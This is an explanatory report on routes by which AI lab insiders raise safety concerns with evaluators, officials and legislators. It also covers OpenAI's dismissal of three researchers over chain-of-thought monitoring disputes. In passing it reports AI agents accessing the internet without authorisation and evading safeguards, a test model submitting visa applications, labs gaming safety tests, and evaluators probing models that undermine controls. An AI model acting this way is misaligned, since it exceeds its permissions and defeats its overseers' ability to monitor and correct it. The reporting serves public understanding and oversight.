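Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which republishes a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the fullest account of how Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang lost their jobs.

The background is a disagreement about how models should reason. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In 2025, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that companies should preserve the ability to monitor this reasoning. The co-authors included Wang and leading figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

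In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new models that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Greenblatt drafted a proposal asking companies to avoid the change. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal. Balesni says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending it to Greenblatt.

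Korbak was also in touch with Greenblatt, because OpenAI had named Korbak to the team that worked with METR on the Hugging Face inquiry, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs. The two communicated on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak had complained inside the company that METR would not get enough access. According to OpenAI, Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property.

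The dispute came to a head in September:

- On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused".
- Within weeks, an OpenAI official announced an internal investigation into the leak.
- In late September, the security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. It suspected them of passing details of model designs to an outside researcher. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. On the phones they saw that some of the three had set their Signal chats with him to delete automatically.
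- On 1 October, a week after those meetings, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. It had signed the White House accord, which commits companies to work with outside evaluators, two days earlier.

The Hindustan Times account gives both sides' answers to most of the questions that followed, and the two agree on very few of them.

| | OpenAI | The researchers |
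|---|---|---|
| Whether they mishandled sensitive information | An internal investigation found that they broke clear policies | They never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company |
| Which information it was | Not stated in public | They never received a written explanation |
| Use of Signal | Not an approved tool, but not the only reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley |
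| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not the problem | She had asked OpenAI to remove it, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately |
| Whether raising safety concerns played a part | No | Balesni believes that it did |

Neither side disputes the phone searches, the use of Signal or the dismissals. No public evidence shows that any of the three gave The Information its story. Greenblatt denies he was a source for it, and METR has since hired him.

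The two accounts may be less contradictory than they look. Suppose Korbak discussed the Hugging Face logs with Greenblatt on Signal. OpenAI could call that mishandling sensitive information, because the app was not approved. Korbak could honestly reply that he disclosed nothing improper, because Greenblatt was working on the inquiry and, according to the Associated Press, Korbak regarded "talking to METR" as his job. This reading fits Korbak's statement that OpenAI told him he had "interacted with a third party through unsanctioned channels". It would not explain Wang's dismissal, and OpenAI has said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

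The messages might have settled part of the argument. Automatic deletion protects a conversation if someone steals or seizes the phone, but it also destroys evidence that the conversation was innocent. An insider who expects to need proof that a contact was authorised would do better to keep the authorisation in writing and talk somewhere the company allows.

OpenAI's refusal to give details has damaged its credibility with people who already distrusted it, but the refusal proves little. thezvi recalls that OpenAI told Leopold Aschenbrenner exactly which action led to his dismissal in 2024, and that the explanation made the company look worse. Employers also have legal and ethical reasons not to discuss former staff in public. Without details, outsiders cannot judge how serious the alleged breach was, and the researchers say they cannot either.

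In a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the three asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Their recommendations did not include a request for their jobs back. A research leader at OpenAI told staff in a memo that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations.

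### The case for secrecy

OpenAI is understandably worried about revealing model designs. They could determine which company wins a very valuable race, and a rival could learn one from a talkative employee without stealing it. Anthropic makes a similar case for withholding information about computing power and training, and adds that some of what it knows could help malicious actors.

Spies are a problem too, as Aschenbrenner warned OpenAI's board in 2023. Each outside organisation that holds a developer's secrets gives foreign intelligence services another target, and an evaluator's network may be easier to break into than a frontier developer's. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to publicly available models, and had later probed its infrastructure systematically. It believes they reached nothing sensitive in either case. METR's *How we protect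 confidential information* (2026) describes sensible precautions, which include restricting most services to approved devices and letting researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to work with.

A leak can also damage safety directly. After The Information's story, Pachocki worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. If rivals learn of a technique that makes a model stronger but hides its reasoning, some of them may copy it. Insiders who want to stop the technique from spreading therefore have their own reason to keep the details secret, and Balesni's account of removing secrets from his proposal suggests he accepted this.

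These are good arguments for controlling what staff disclose, but much weaker ones for leaving staff unsure whom they may talk to. A company can forbid any discussion of architecture, name the evaluators employees may talk to about everything else, and specify an app for those conversations. Anthropic's instructions to staff about METR come fairly close to that.

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has published a count of how many feel this way. But the dismissals could have this effect even if they were fair. If OpenAI had a strong case against all three but told nobody what they had done, cautious employees would still have to guess what was allowed, and the safest choice would be to avoid evaluators altogether. Any confidentiality rule is meant to deter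 some disclosures, but here the deterrence may also have discouraged the conversations that OpenAI says it wants.

thezvi argues that the company's statement of support for open dialogue settles nothing, because OpenAI would have made it whether or not it meant it. Clear written rules would be better evidence, as would a few employees who had spoken to evaluators about something awkward and still had good careers a year later.

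### What OpenAI's staff can tell evaluators now

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said it would give the assessors access to unfinished models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the responsible staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. The individual agreements are considerably more restrictive than that list suggests.

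Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls placed on them or their successors. OpenAI approves in advance which employees the team can speak to freely. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the team, they must bring OpenAI in before the conversation gets substantive. OpenAI replied that the team can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

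Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions, according to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. So an employee who is not on the list can probably get a technical worry to Apollo, as long as they don't mind OpenAI knowing who raised it. An employee who fears retaliation would be hardly better off telling Apollo than telling a manager.

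Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December examining OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and can request redactions. It also does not let Transluce publish results about models that exist only inside the company, which are often the subject of insiders' most serious worries.

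Under the agreement, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee and can also take disagreements over access or redactions there. OpenAI's internal reporting policy lacks this feature. If a researcher whom OpenAI makes available points Transluce to a real flaw in the tests, directors may read about it even though the public never does.

METR's first assessment will cover misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire, a lab that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

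None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out. If an employee knows that the company skipped a promised test, none of these evaluators is assigned to investigate it. They are also unlikely to find out by chance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees talk among themselves.

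The three dismissed researchers see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni said that in the week he left, he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why those conversations were necessary, given what Altman had promised. OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed that they intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.

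METR had proposed in October that developers let evaluators interview staff privately. Under Apollo's terms, an unapproved employee cannot have a substantive private conversation with evaluators, because OpenAI has to know about it first.

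## Consulting national security officials

Unlike outside evaluators, some government officials can make a company act on a finding. In 2026, the US government put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company had to negotiate to get the controls lifted. Many officials also hold security clearances, so in principle an insider can give them details that would be dangerous to publish. However, it is hard to find out what officials do with a private warning.

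### Who the officials are

Several offices in Washington share responsibility for dealing with dangerous AI, while Britain has gathered most of its government's AI expertise in the AI Security Institute, part of its science and technology department.

| Official or body | What they can do about a dangerous model | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| White House staff | Brief the president, draft executive orders, call in chief executives | They need the president's support |
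| Defence Department | Set conditions in contracts, drop a supplier, declare it a threat to the supply chain | Most of its leverage comes from being a customer |
| Intelligence agencies | Examine models before release, warn of foreign spying | Companies submit models voluntarily |
| Commerce Department | Restrict exports of a model, test models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The testing is voluntary |
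| Justice Department, including the FBI | Investigate and prosecute | It needs a suspected violation of law |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models, publish findings, advise ministers | It cannot block a release |

In early summer 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting frontier developers to submit new models for a 30-day safety review. The reporters Sanger and Volz called the system full of loopholes. For example, it leaves out open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) describes a voluntary partnership in which intelligence agencies screen models before release. Reviewers may therefore never see a model that a company keeps for its own use, and many of the employees who talked to reporters that year worried most about unreleased models.

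The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force's members include representatives of the FBI and the department's National Security Division. Its job is to coordinate cases involving misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. An employee with evidence that spies have stolen a model would have an obvious reason to contact it, unlike one worried about a lawful but reckless training run.

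The British institute is a natural contact for staff at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The institute tests models that developers share with it and can take a serious finding to ministers. But Britain has no law specifically for stopping a frontier model, so ministers would mostly have to rely on persuasion.

### How a briefing comes about

Most briefings that become public come from companies. A frontier developer employs people to deal with government, officials know whom to call, and the company's lawyers can approve the material in advance. Nobody who takes part risks their job. The drawback is that officials hear the company's judgement of its own risks. In late June 2026, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff concluded that a suspicious test could continue, so a company briefing that week would probably have reassured officials.

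An individual employee has no routine for contacting national security officials. Some employees know an official personally, because people move between AI companies and government. Others could go through a lawyer or send the FBI a tip, as any member of the public can. The official might ask for documents, bring in a technical specialist or do nothing, and the employee may never learn what the official did.

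There is far less public evidence of individual employees approaching national security officials than of companies briefing them. Reporters quickly identified the participants in a September 2026 meeting between Anthropic and two senior officials. There seems to be no comparable account of a named employee who privately raised a technical concern with a national security official and got a decision changed. Such conversations may still be fairly common, because successful ones, like successful internal reports, tend to stay private.

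US trade-secret law may deter some insiders from consulting officials. Its whistleblower exemption covers a confidential disclosure to an official only when the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so a warning about a danger that breaks no law may not be protected.

A good briefing also has to account for what each side doesn't know. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre, a former Pentagon official, thought that worried technologists were "a little out of their depth" on the implications for national security, and that many security people were not up to speed on where the technology might be going. Officials already have plenty of people to advise them about China, so an insider would do better to bring facts they can't get elsewhere, such as what a model did, what systems it could reach and what the company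 is about to decide.

### The Gladstone report

The best-documented case of AI lab staff taking their worries to the US government went through an intermediary, Gladstone AI, a small company that briefs officials on AI. In March 2024 it published a report that the State Department had commissioned. For the report, Gladstone spoke to more than 200 experts inside and outside AI companies, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*. The report quoted some lab employees without naming them or their companies.

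One insider said their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another feared that their lab could not contain the human-level AI it expected to build soon. Many technical staff privately believed that a sophisticated attacker could steal their labs' models with sustained effort. An expert with direct knowledge of one lab judged that it was gaming its safety tests. A developer that knows the test questions in advance can adjust a model to pass, but this may only teach the model to hide the dangerous behaviour.

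The worries about containment and security look more justified after the Hugging Face incident and the lapses at OpenAI. But nobody outside the project can tell whether the original warnings were about OpenAI.

Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said that many people talked to his team because they expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. The interviews let them reach the government and keep their jobs. He called the project "a de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid a catastrophe.

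The authors recommended a legal limit on the computing power a company may use to train a model, a new federal agency to oversee the limit, and tighter controls on the manufacture and export of AI chips. They also advised regulators not to rely heavily on safety tests, which can reveal a dangerous capability but can't show that a model has none.

Very little of this became policy that can be traced to the report. Congress has not created the limit or the agency. The government tightened controls on chip exports again over the following year, but it had been restricting them since October 2022 and had its own reasons to continue. Its approach to testing is more or less the opposite of what the report recommended, since its 2026 system relies heavily on a review shortly before release. By then Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety, so even a recommendation that the Biden administration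 had accepted might not have lasted.

There is no public evidence that the interviews changed a particular decision, probably in part because the employees were anonymous. Anonymity protected them, but an official who read that one lab had poor containment would not have known which lab to call. The State Department may have received more details from the authors in private, which would have made the warnings much more useful. The warnings still reached the public as concerns about the industry in general, and no single company had to answer them.

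### Anthropic's dealings with officials in 2026

Anthropic has had more visible contact with national security officials than any other frontier developer, and much of it has gone badly. Early in 2026 the company was negotiating with the Defence Department over military use of its models. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the talks broke down over autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*, adds that the Pentagon considered Anthropic's terms an infringement on the military's authority. The department then blacklisted the company as a threat to the US supply chain. Anthropic sued, and the case was still active in September.

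Morning Consult (2026) polled 1,976 American adults on 25 February and found that 47% considered penalising Anthropic to be government overreach, while 29% thought it necessary for national security. Anthropic was disputing contract terms rather than reporting a danger, but the dispute showed how severely the Pentagon was prepared to treat a supplier that would not accept its terms.

A second conflict began in April, when Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from wide release because it was so good at cyberattacks. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* quotes General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency, as confirming that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The essay credits this discovery with prompting the executive order on voluntary reviews. When Anthropic released a scaled-back version, Fable 5,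 the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic then disabled both, presumably because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones.

If the essay is right about the cause, officials acted quickly after seeing a model defeat their own defences. That is encouraging for an insider who can offer a demonstration, but less relevant to one who has only a worrying test log. It also does not show that a private warning from an employee had any effect, since Anthropic had openly withheld Mythos because of its abilities.

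Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, then negotiated with officials on the company's behalf and persuaded them to lift the export controls. This is the clearest case in 2026 of private talks changing a government decision about a frontier model. Anthropic may have improved its security in return, in which case the talks also reduced the danger.

On 15 September Brown was in touch with officials again, this time to discuss safety risks virtually with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Three days earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for regulation and a slower pace of development, and Trump had dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax". Michael had helped lead the failed contract talks and had publicly rejected Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill all humans. Lutnick, according to people familiar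 with the matter, wanted to counter negative messages about AI before the November elections.

Nothing public shows that the meeting changed a decision. A Defence Department official said that the department kept in contact with frontier AI companies and that its stance on Anthropic "has not changed". The Straits Times does not report that Brown asked for anything specific, so it is hard to say what would have counted as success. Two weeks later the government reached an agreement with the industry, but the available account of its origins does not mention Brown.

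### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, an Associated Press report, describes four voluntary steps for the companies, including setting up internal controls, working with an independent external auditor, and creating a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Trump called it "morally binding", which in practice means no court will enforce it. Some of the companies were already doing part of what it calls for.

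The idea apparently came from a private conversation, though a different kind from Brown's. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced it to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, at the previous week's state dinner. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), Zuckerberg sat next to the House speaker, Mike Johnson, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then talked to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about principles that the big companies could all accept, and shared a draft with other executives before they met Trump.

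Gold relied on a source familiar with the events, and a participant may have overstated Zuckerberg's part. But in this account, nobody had to disclose a hidden danger for the accord to be written. WSVN describes the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about the technology. Those fears had grown after a public resignation and several publicised hacking incidents. The officials who had heard Brown may have been more willing to accept outside auditors, but no evidence of this has emerged.

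The accord now has some deadlines. Officials met the signatories on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. If a company has not hired its auditor by the deadline, or the auditor has not seen the important systems, an employee could report the broken commitment to the White House, even though breaking it is not illegal.

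Officials have shown little interest in stricter measures. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump confirmed that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. A warning to one of its leaders is therefore only a step or two from the president.

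The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until about the middle of February 2027, to assess the risks and recommend a role for the federal government. At its first meeting it agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) notes that the force did not discuss new laws or rules.

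The most important part of the plan for insiders is a reporting system that Michael will build. It should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. That week, the force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

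Stan describes this as a system for AI companies to use. It is an open question whether an employee could use it to report something the company had left out. The OpenAI team that noticed forbidden internet access in May 2026 would have been well placed to file an early warning. But if the system accepted reports only from the company, the managers who misjudged the problem might have had to decide whether to report it.

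Trump said the force would also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). His list does not mention the companies' employees. Clayton has no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), so he will need technical help to judge what he hears. He does have other relevant experience, having chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which runs a large programme for whistleblowers and pays some of them.

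The force's creation is hard to attribute to a private warning, because by the time Trump named its leader, the Hugging Face breach had been public for more than two months and lawmakers of both parties were reacting to Coxon's resignation. The force's effect on later warnings will be easier to judge once Michael's reporting system exists.

### What practitioners think of the risk

A survey of people in the national security field suggests that many would take an insider's concern seriously, although Trump's public scorn could give the impression that his officials would dismiss it. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute and collected answers from 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026. It kept the responses confidential and published only combined figures and some unattributed quotations.

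The respondents included current and former civilian officials, military officers, and academic and technical experts. Among them, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) mentions, were former under secretaries and retired flag officers. Some 87% were serving or had served in the US government, and the median respondent had ten years' experience there. They answered more than 70 questions on the timing of advanced AI, its risks, its military uses and government policy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report these results:

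- 63% expected AI systems with roughly human-level general abilities by 2032, and 80% by 2035.
- Asked how likely it was that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, the median respondent answered 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%.
- One in four put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 10% or higher.
- Of those who answered both questions, 61% rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable.
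- 72% placed misuse by adversaries among the top three threats, compared with 39% for humans gradually ceding agency to AI.
- 96% wanted a human to make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The respondents were worried even before the most alarming news of the summer, since the survey closed the day before Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. But they were not a random sample of officials. More than 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so a typical official probably knows less about the subject and may care less. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The figures are best read as the views of experienced people who follow AI closely, who are also the people most likely to agree to meet an insider.

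An employee who reports that a foreign hacker could steal or misuse a model is describing something that officials already fear, as the ranking of threats shows. Loss of control is less familiar to them, and the wide spread of estimates shows that even interested practitioners disagree about it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* also reports that 70% of respondents believed AI was already meaningfully increasing the risk of biological weapons development. One speaker there found more agreement on this among security practitioners than among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. Officials may sometimes be sympathetic to a concern because they already share it, whether or not the evidence is good.

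The survey is also relevant to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Among respondents, 56% supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that act without human authorisation, and 52% supported a ban on using AI in mass surveillance. These majorities are small, but the restrictions Anthropic asked for were not fringe positions within the national security world.

Respondents had much less faith in the institutions that would have to act. They clearly stated that no mechanism exists for responding to a warning sign that humans are losing control of an AI system. Asked about shortfalls in defending against AI threats, 59% chose speed of response and 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *85% экспертов по нацбезопасности требуют надзора за ИИ до развёртывания моделей* (2026) that 85% wanted oversight before models reach advanced capability thresholds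 and 93% supported some kind of regulation.

Cybersecurity Dive highlighted the government's inability to verify frontier labs' claims about their models. Respondents worried that officials who depend on the industry for expertise could end up serving its interests. Insiders could help with verification by telling officials which of a company's claims to doubt. But when an insider and the company disagree, an official without independent testers may have no way to tell who is right.

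### Reasons to choose officials

National security officials can act on a danger even when the company has broken no safety law. The export controls on Anthropic's models are the best example, because the government used an existing power and did not have to prove that the company had violated an AI statute. For an insider whose company has ignored a serious warning, going to these officials may be the only outside route that could produce an order within days. But officials can also misuse such powers or direct them at the wrong target. Restricting foreign users, for example, does nothing about a model misbehaving on the company's own servers.

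National security work also involves acting on uncertain evidence. Sanger and Volz recall that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney's "1 percent doctrine" held that the government must respond to even a remote possibility if the consequences would be terrible enough. By that standard, an insider would not need to prove that a catastrophe is likely. The best-known precedent for such a scientific warning is the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. However, officials who are ready to act on thin evidence are more likely to act on a mistake, including one made by an AI employee.

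Secrecy can be useful to the insider as well as the government, because officials can privately consider evidence that would help attackers if it became public. The December meeting on the accord touched on a subject of this kind. The White House said that officials and companies had discussed recent discoveries affecting cryptography, the mathematics that protects private communications, and that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". A clearance means only that the government trusts the official with secrets. It doesn't release an employee from a confidentiality agreement or make the official an expert on AI.

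A quiet approach avoids public alarm and may leave the insider's career intact, which Gladstone's interviewees valued because they expected to have more influence by staying. It also avoids advertising a risky technique to competitors. However, the official can easily ignore a warning that nobody else knows about, because there is no outside pressure to act.

### Reasons to hesitate

An official generally has no legal duty to answer an informal warning. Some people in the Trump administration wanted to do more about AI safety but did not want to cross the president, former officials told Sanger and Volz. Michael Garcia, who left the government's cybersecurity agency in June 2026, described "a fear of getting ahead of the president". An insider could therefore convince an official and still get no result. The Super Intelligence Force might help, since its leaders have a deadline and direct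 access to Trump. But its first public statements were about what companies must report, and it has not publicly promised anything to employees who come forward.

Private conversations also leave no public record. A freedom-of-information request may fail because US law exempts classified material and confidential business information. Insiders can keep a dated copy of their own warning, but taking company documents they have no right to keep may give their employer a good reason to dismiss them.

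A more serious objection is that many officials want the technology to advance quickly. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June, Trump directed the department to supply frontier models to soldiers and intelligence analysts more quickly. Clayton explained his new job by saying that "the risk of not being first is high". CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that US leaders see AI as risky but, when they think about China, are mainly concerned with technological competition.

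Warning national security officials about a powerful model can make them want it. A defence official who hears that a model can break into almost anything may ask how soon the military can have it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes a broader complaint, arguing that combining AI safety with national security has weakened the thresholds for acceptable risk, and that societies should set those thresholds through democratic deliberation. Whatever their motives, insiders who brief officials in private move part of that decision out of public view.

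Insiders can stress that models are unreliable and poorly secured without asking national security officials to give up on winning the AI race. A military that wants to use a model needs it to follow orders, and an agent that ignores its boundaries is a liability on a battlefield. Officials who care mainly about China have a strong interest in preventing the theft of American models. This approach works less well for an insider who believes the race itself is the danger. As Mitre explained, a moratorium would deal with the problem of a rogue AI, but it could let China or another country pull ahead and perhaps turn the technology into a weapon.

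The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes it riskier for the company's employees to report concerns to the Pentagon. Michael helped lead the failed negotiations, and he is now building the system through which companies will report incidents. Employees may reasonably worry that a frank report would help the Pentagon in court or give it a new reason to punish the company. Colleagues who support the lawsuit might never forgive whoever made the report. Employees could go to the Commerce Department's testers instead, although Commerce has had its own disagreement with Anthropic over the security of the company's models. They could also approach the UK AI Security Institute, but an American employee would need legal advice before giving technical details to a foreign government. Employees of government contractors have some extra legal protection when they report certain dangers to officials,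 but it cannot stop a department from using the information against their employer.

Finally, the company can usually reach more senior people than the insider can. Garcia said that technology executives had called the president when they heard about a possible new policy they disliked, and that policies had been changed or dropped as a result. Huang advises Trump on AI, and Zuckerberg sat beside the speaker of the House at a dinner. If an engineer persuades a mid-level official, the chief executive may speak to that official's boss within days.

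## Telling legislators and regulators

Technology executives have gotten the White House to change policies by calling the president. Congress is harder to silence that way, because its members answer to different voters and many are not in the president's party. Its committees can publish their findings and draft new laws, but they can't order a company to stop a training run immediately, and passing a bill can take years.

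Regulators can enforce existing laws, but only within the mandate Congress gave them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors. Neither has a mandate over dangerous AI as such, so an insider has to show that the danger also involved misleading or harming someone the agency protects.

In Congress, committee chairs from the majority party decide on hearings and control most subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. Members of the minority can write to companies, but the companies can ignore their letters. Republicans held both chambers throughout 2026, while most of the members pressing AI companies for answers were Democrats.

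### Briefings, testimony and complaints

In a closed briefing, a company or an individual talks privately to members of Congress or, more often, to the staff who draft their questions and bills. Normally nobody publishes a transcript. An employee can ask for a meeting directly or through a lawyer, and staff can use what they learn to write questions without naming the source.

Public testimony starts with an invitation from a committee. The witness usually submits a written statement, summarises it in about five minutes and answers members' questions, and the committee publishes the record. This suits people who have already left the company, since a current employee can hardly testify without the employer finding out. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in a hearing, so a senator can read a company document aloud, but this protection does not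 cover the employee who supplied it.

A formal complaint goes to an agency and alleges that someone broke a particular law. The SEC accepts anonymous complaints if a lawyer files them. If a complaint leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the complainant can receive 10% to 30% of the money the agency collects. Agency staff decide whether to investigate, and the complainant may wait years to learn their decision.

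### Who briefs Congress

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee about new models that were unusually good at hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The models were Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI was releasing in tiers. The briefings also covered the danger to critical infrastructure and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it had held several briefings with House and Senate committees that week.

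These meetings gave staff early information about what the models could do, but the companies chose what to tell them. The meetings also took place before agents at OpenAI first accessed the internet without authorisation, in late May. By August, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee were jointly asking OpenAI for a briefing on the Hugging Face breach. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026) says the two wanted to know how the models got around their safeguards and why OpenAI had not noticed sooner, questions that regular contact with the company had evidently not answered.

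Demonstrations seem to make a stronger impression. In another briefing in April, members of the Homeland Security Committee saw how jailbroken models could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, afterward called the models "very scary" and said they needed guardrails. His colleague Andy Ogles thought Congress was "light years behind". An employee can't take an unreleased model to Capitol Hill, but could tell congressional staff which test to ask the company to run for them.

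Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, briefed members of Congress in September 2026. He left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI ever since. Hinton can get meetings that an unknown engineer at the company can't, but after three years away he lacks the first-hand knowledge of its newest models that the engineer may have.

### The Senate hearing of September 2024

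On 17 September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, and Helen Toner, a former member of its board. Former employees of Google and Meta also testified.

Saunders said he had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions about human-level AI on its own. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's systems would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also accused the company of putting speed ahead of rigorous testing, and thought human-level AI might be as little as three years away. Toner had been on the board that removed Sam Altman in November 2023, though he returned days later. She told the senators that a company's internal safeguards are fragile when there is a lot of money to be made.

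Saunders and Toner both wanted better legal protection for insiders. Saunders also asked for a clear point of contact in government for worried employees, and for independent testing of models before and after release. Toner recommended transparency requirements for developers, outside audits and more technical expertise in government.

The security allegation looks credible in hindsight, since several people familiar with OpenAI described other lapses to Reuters in 2026. But if the company's security was still loose two years later, the Senate testimony had not been enough to fix it. Congress has not set up the contact point either. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would provide some of the protection the witnesses wanted, but it was still pending in November 2026.

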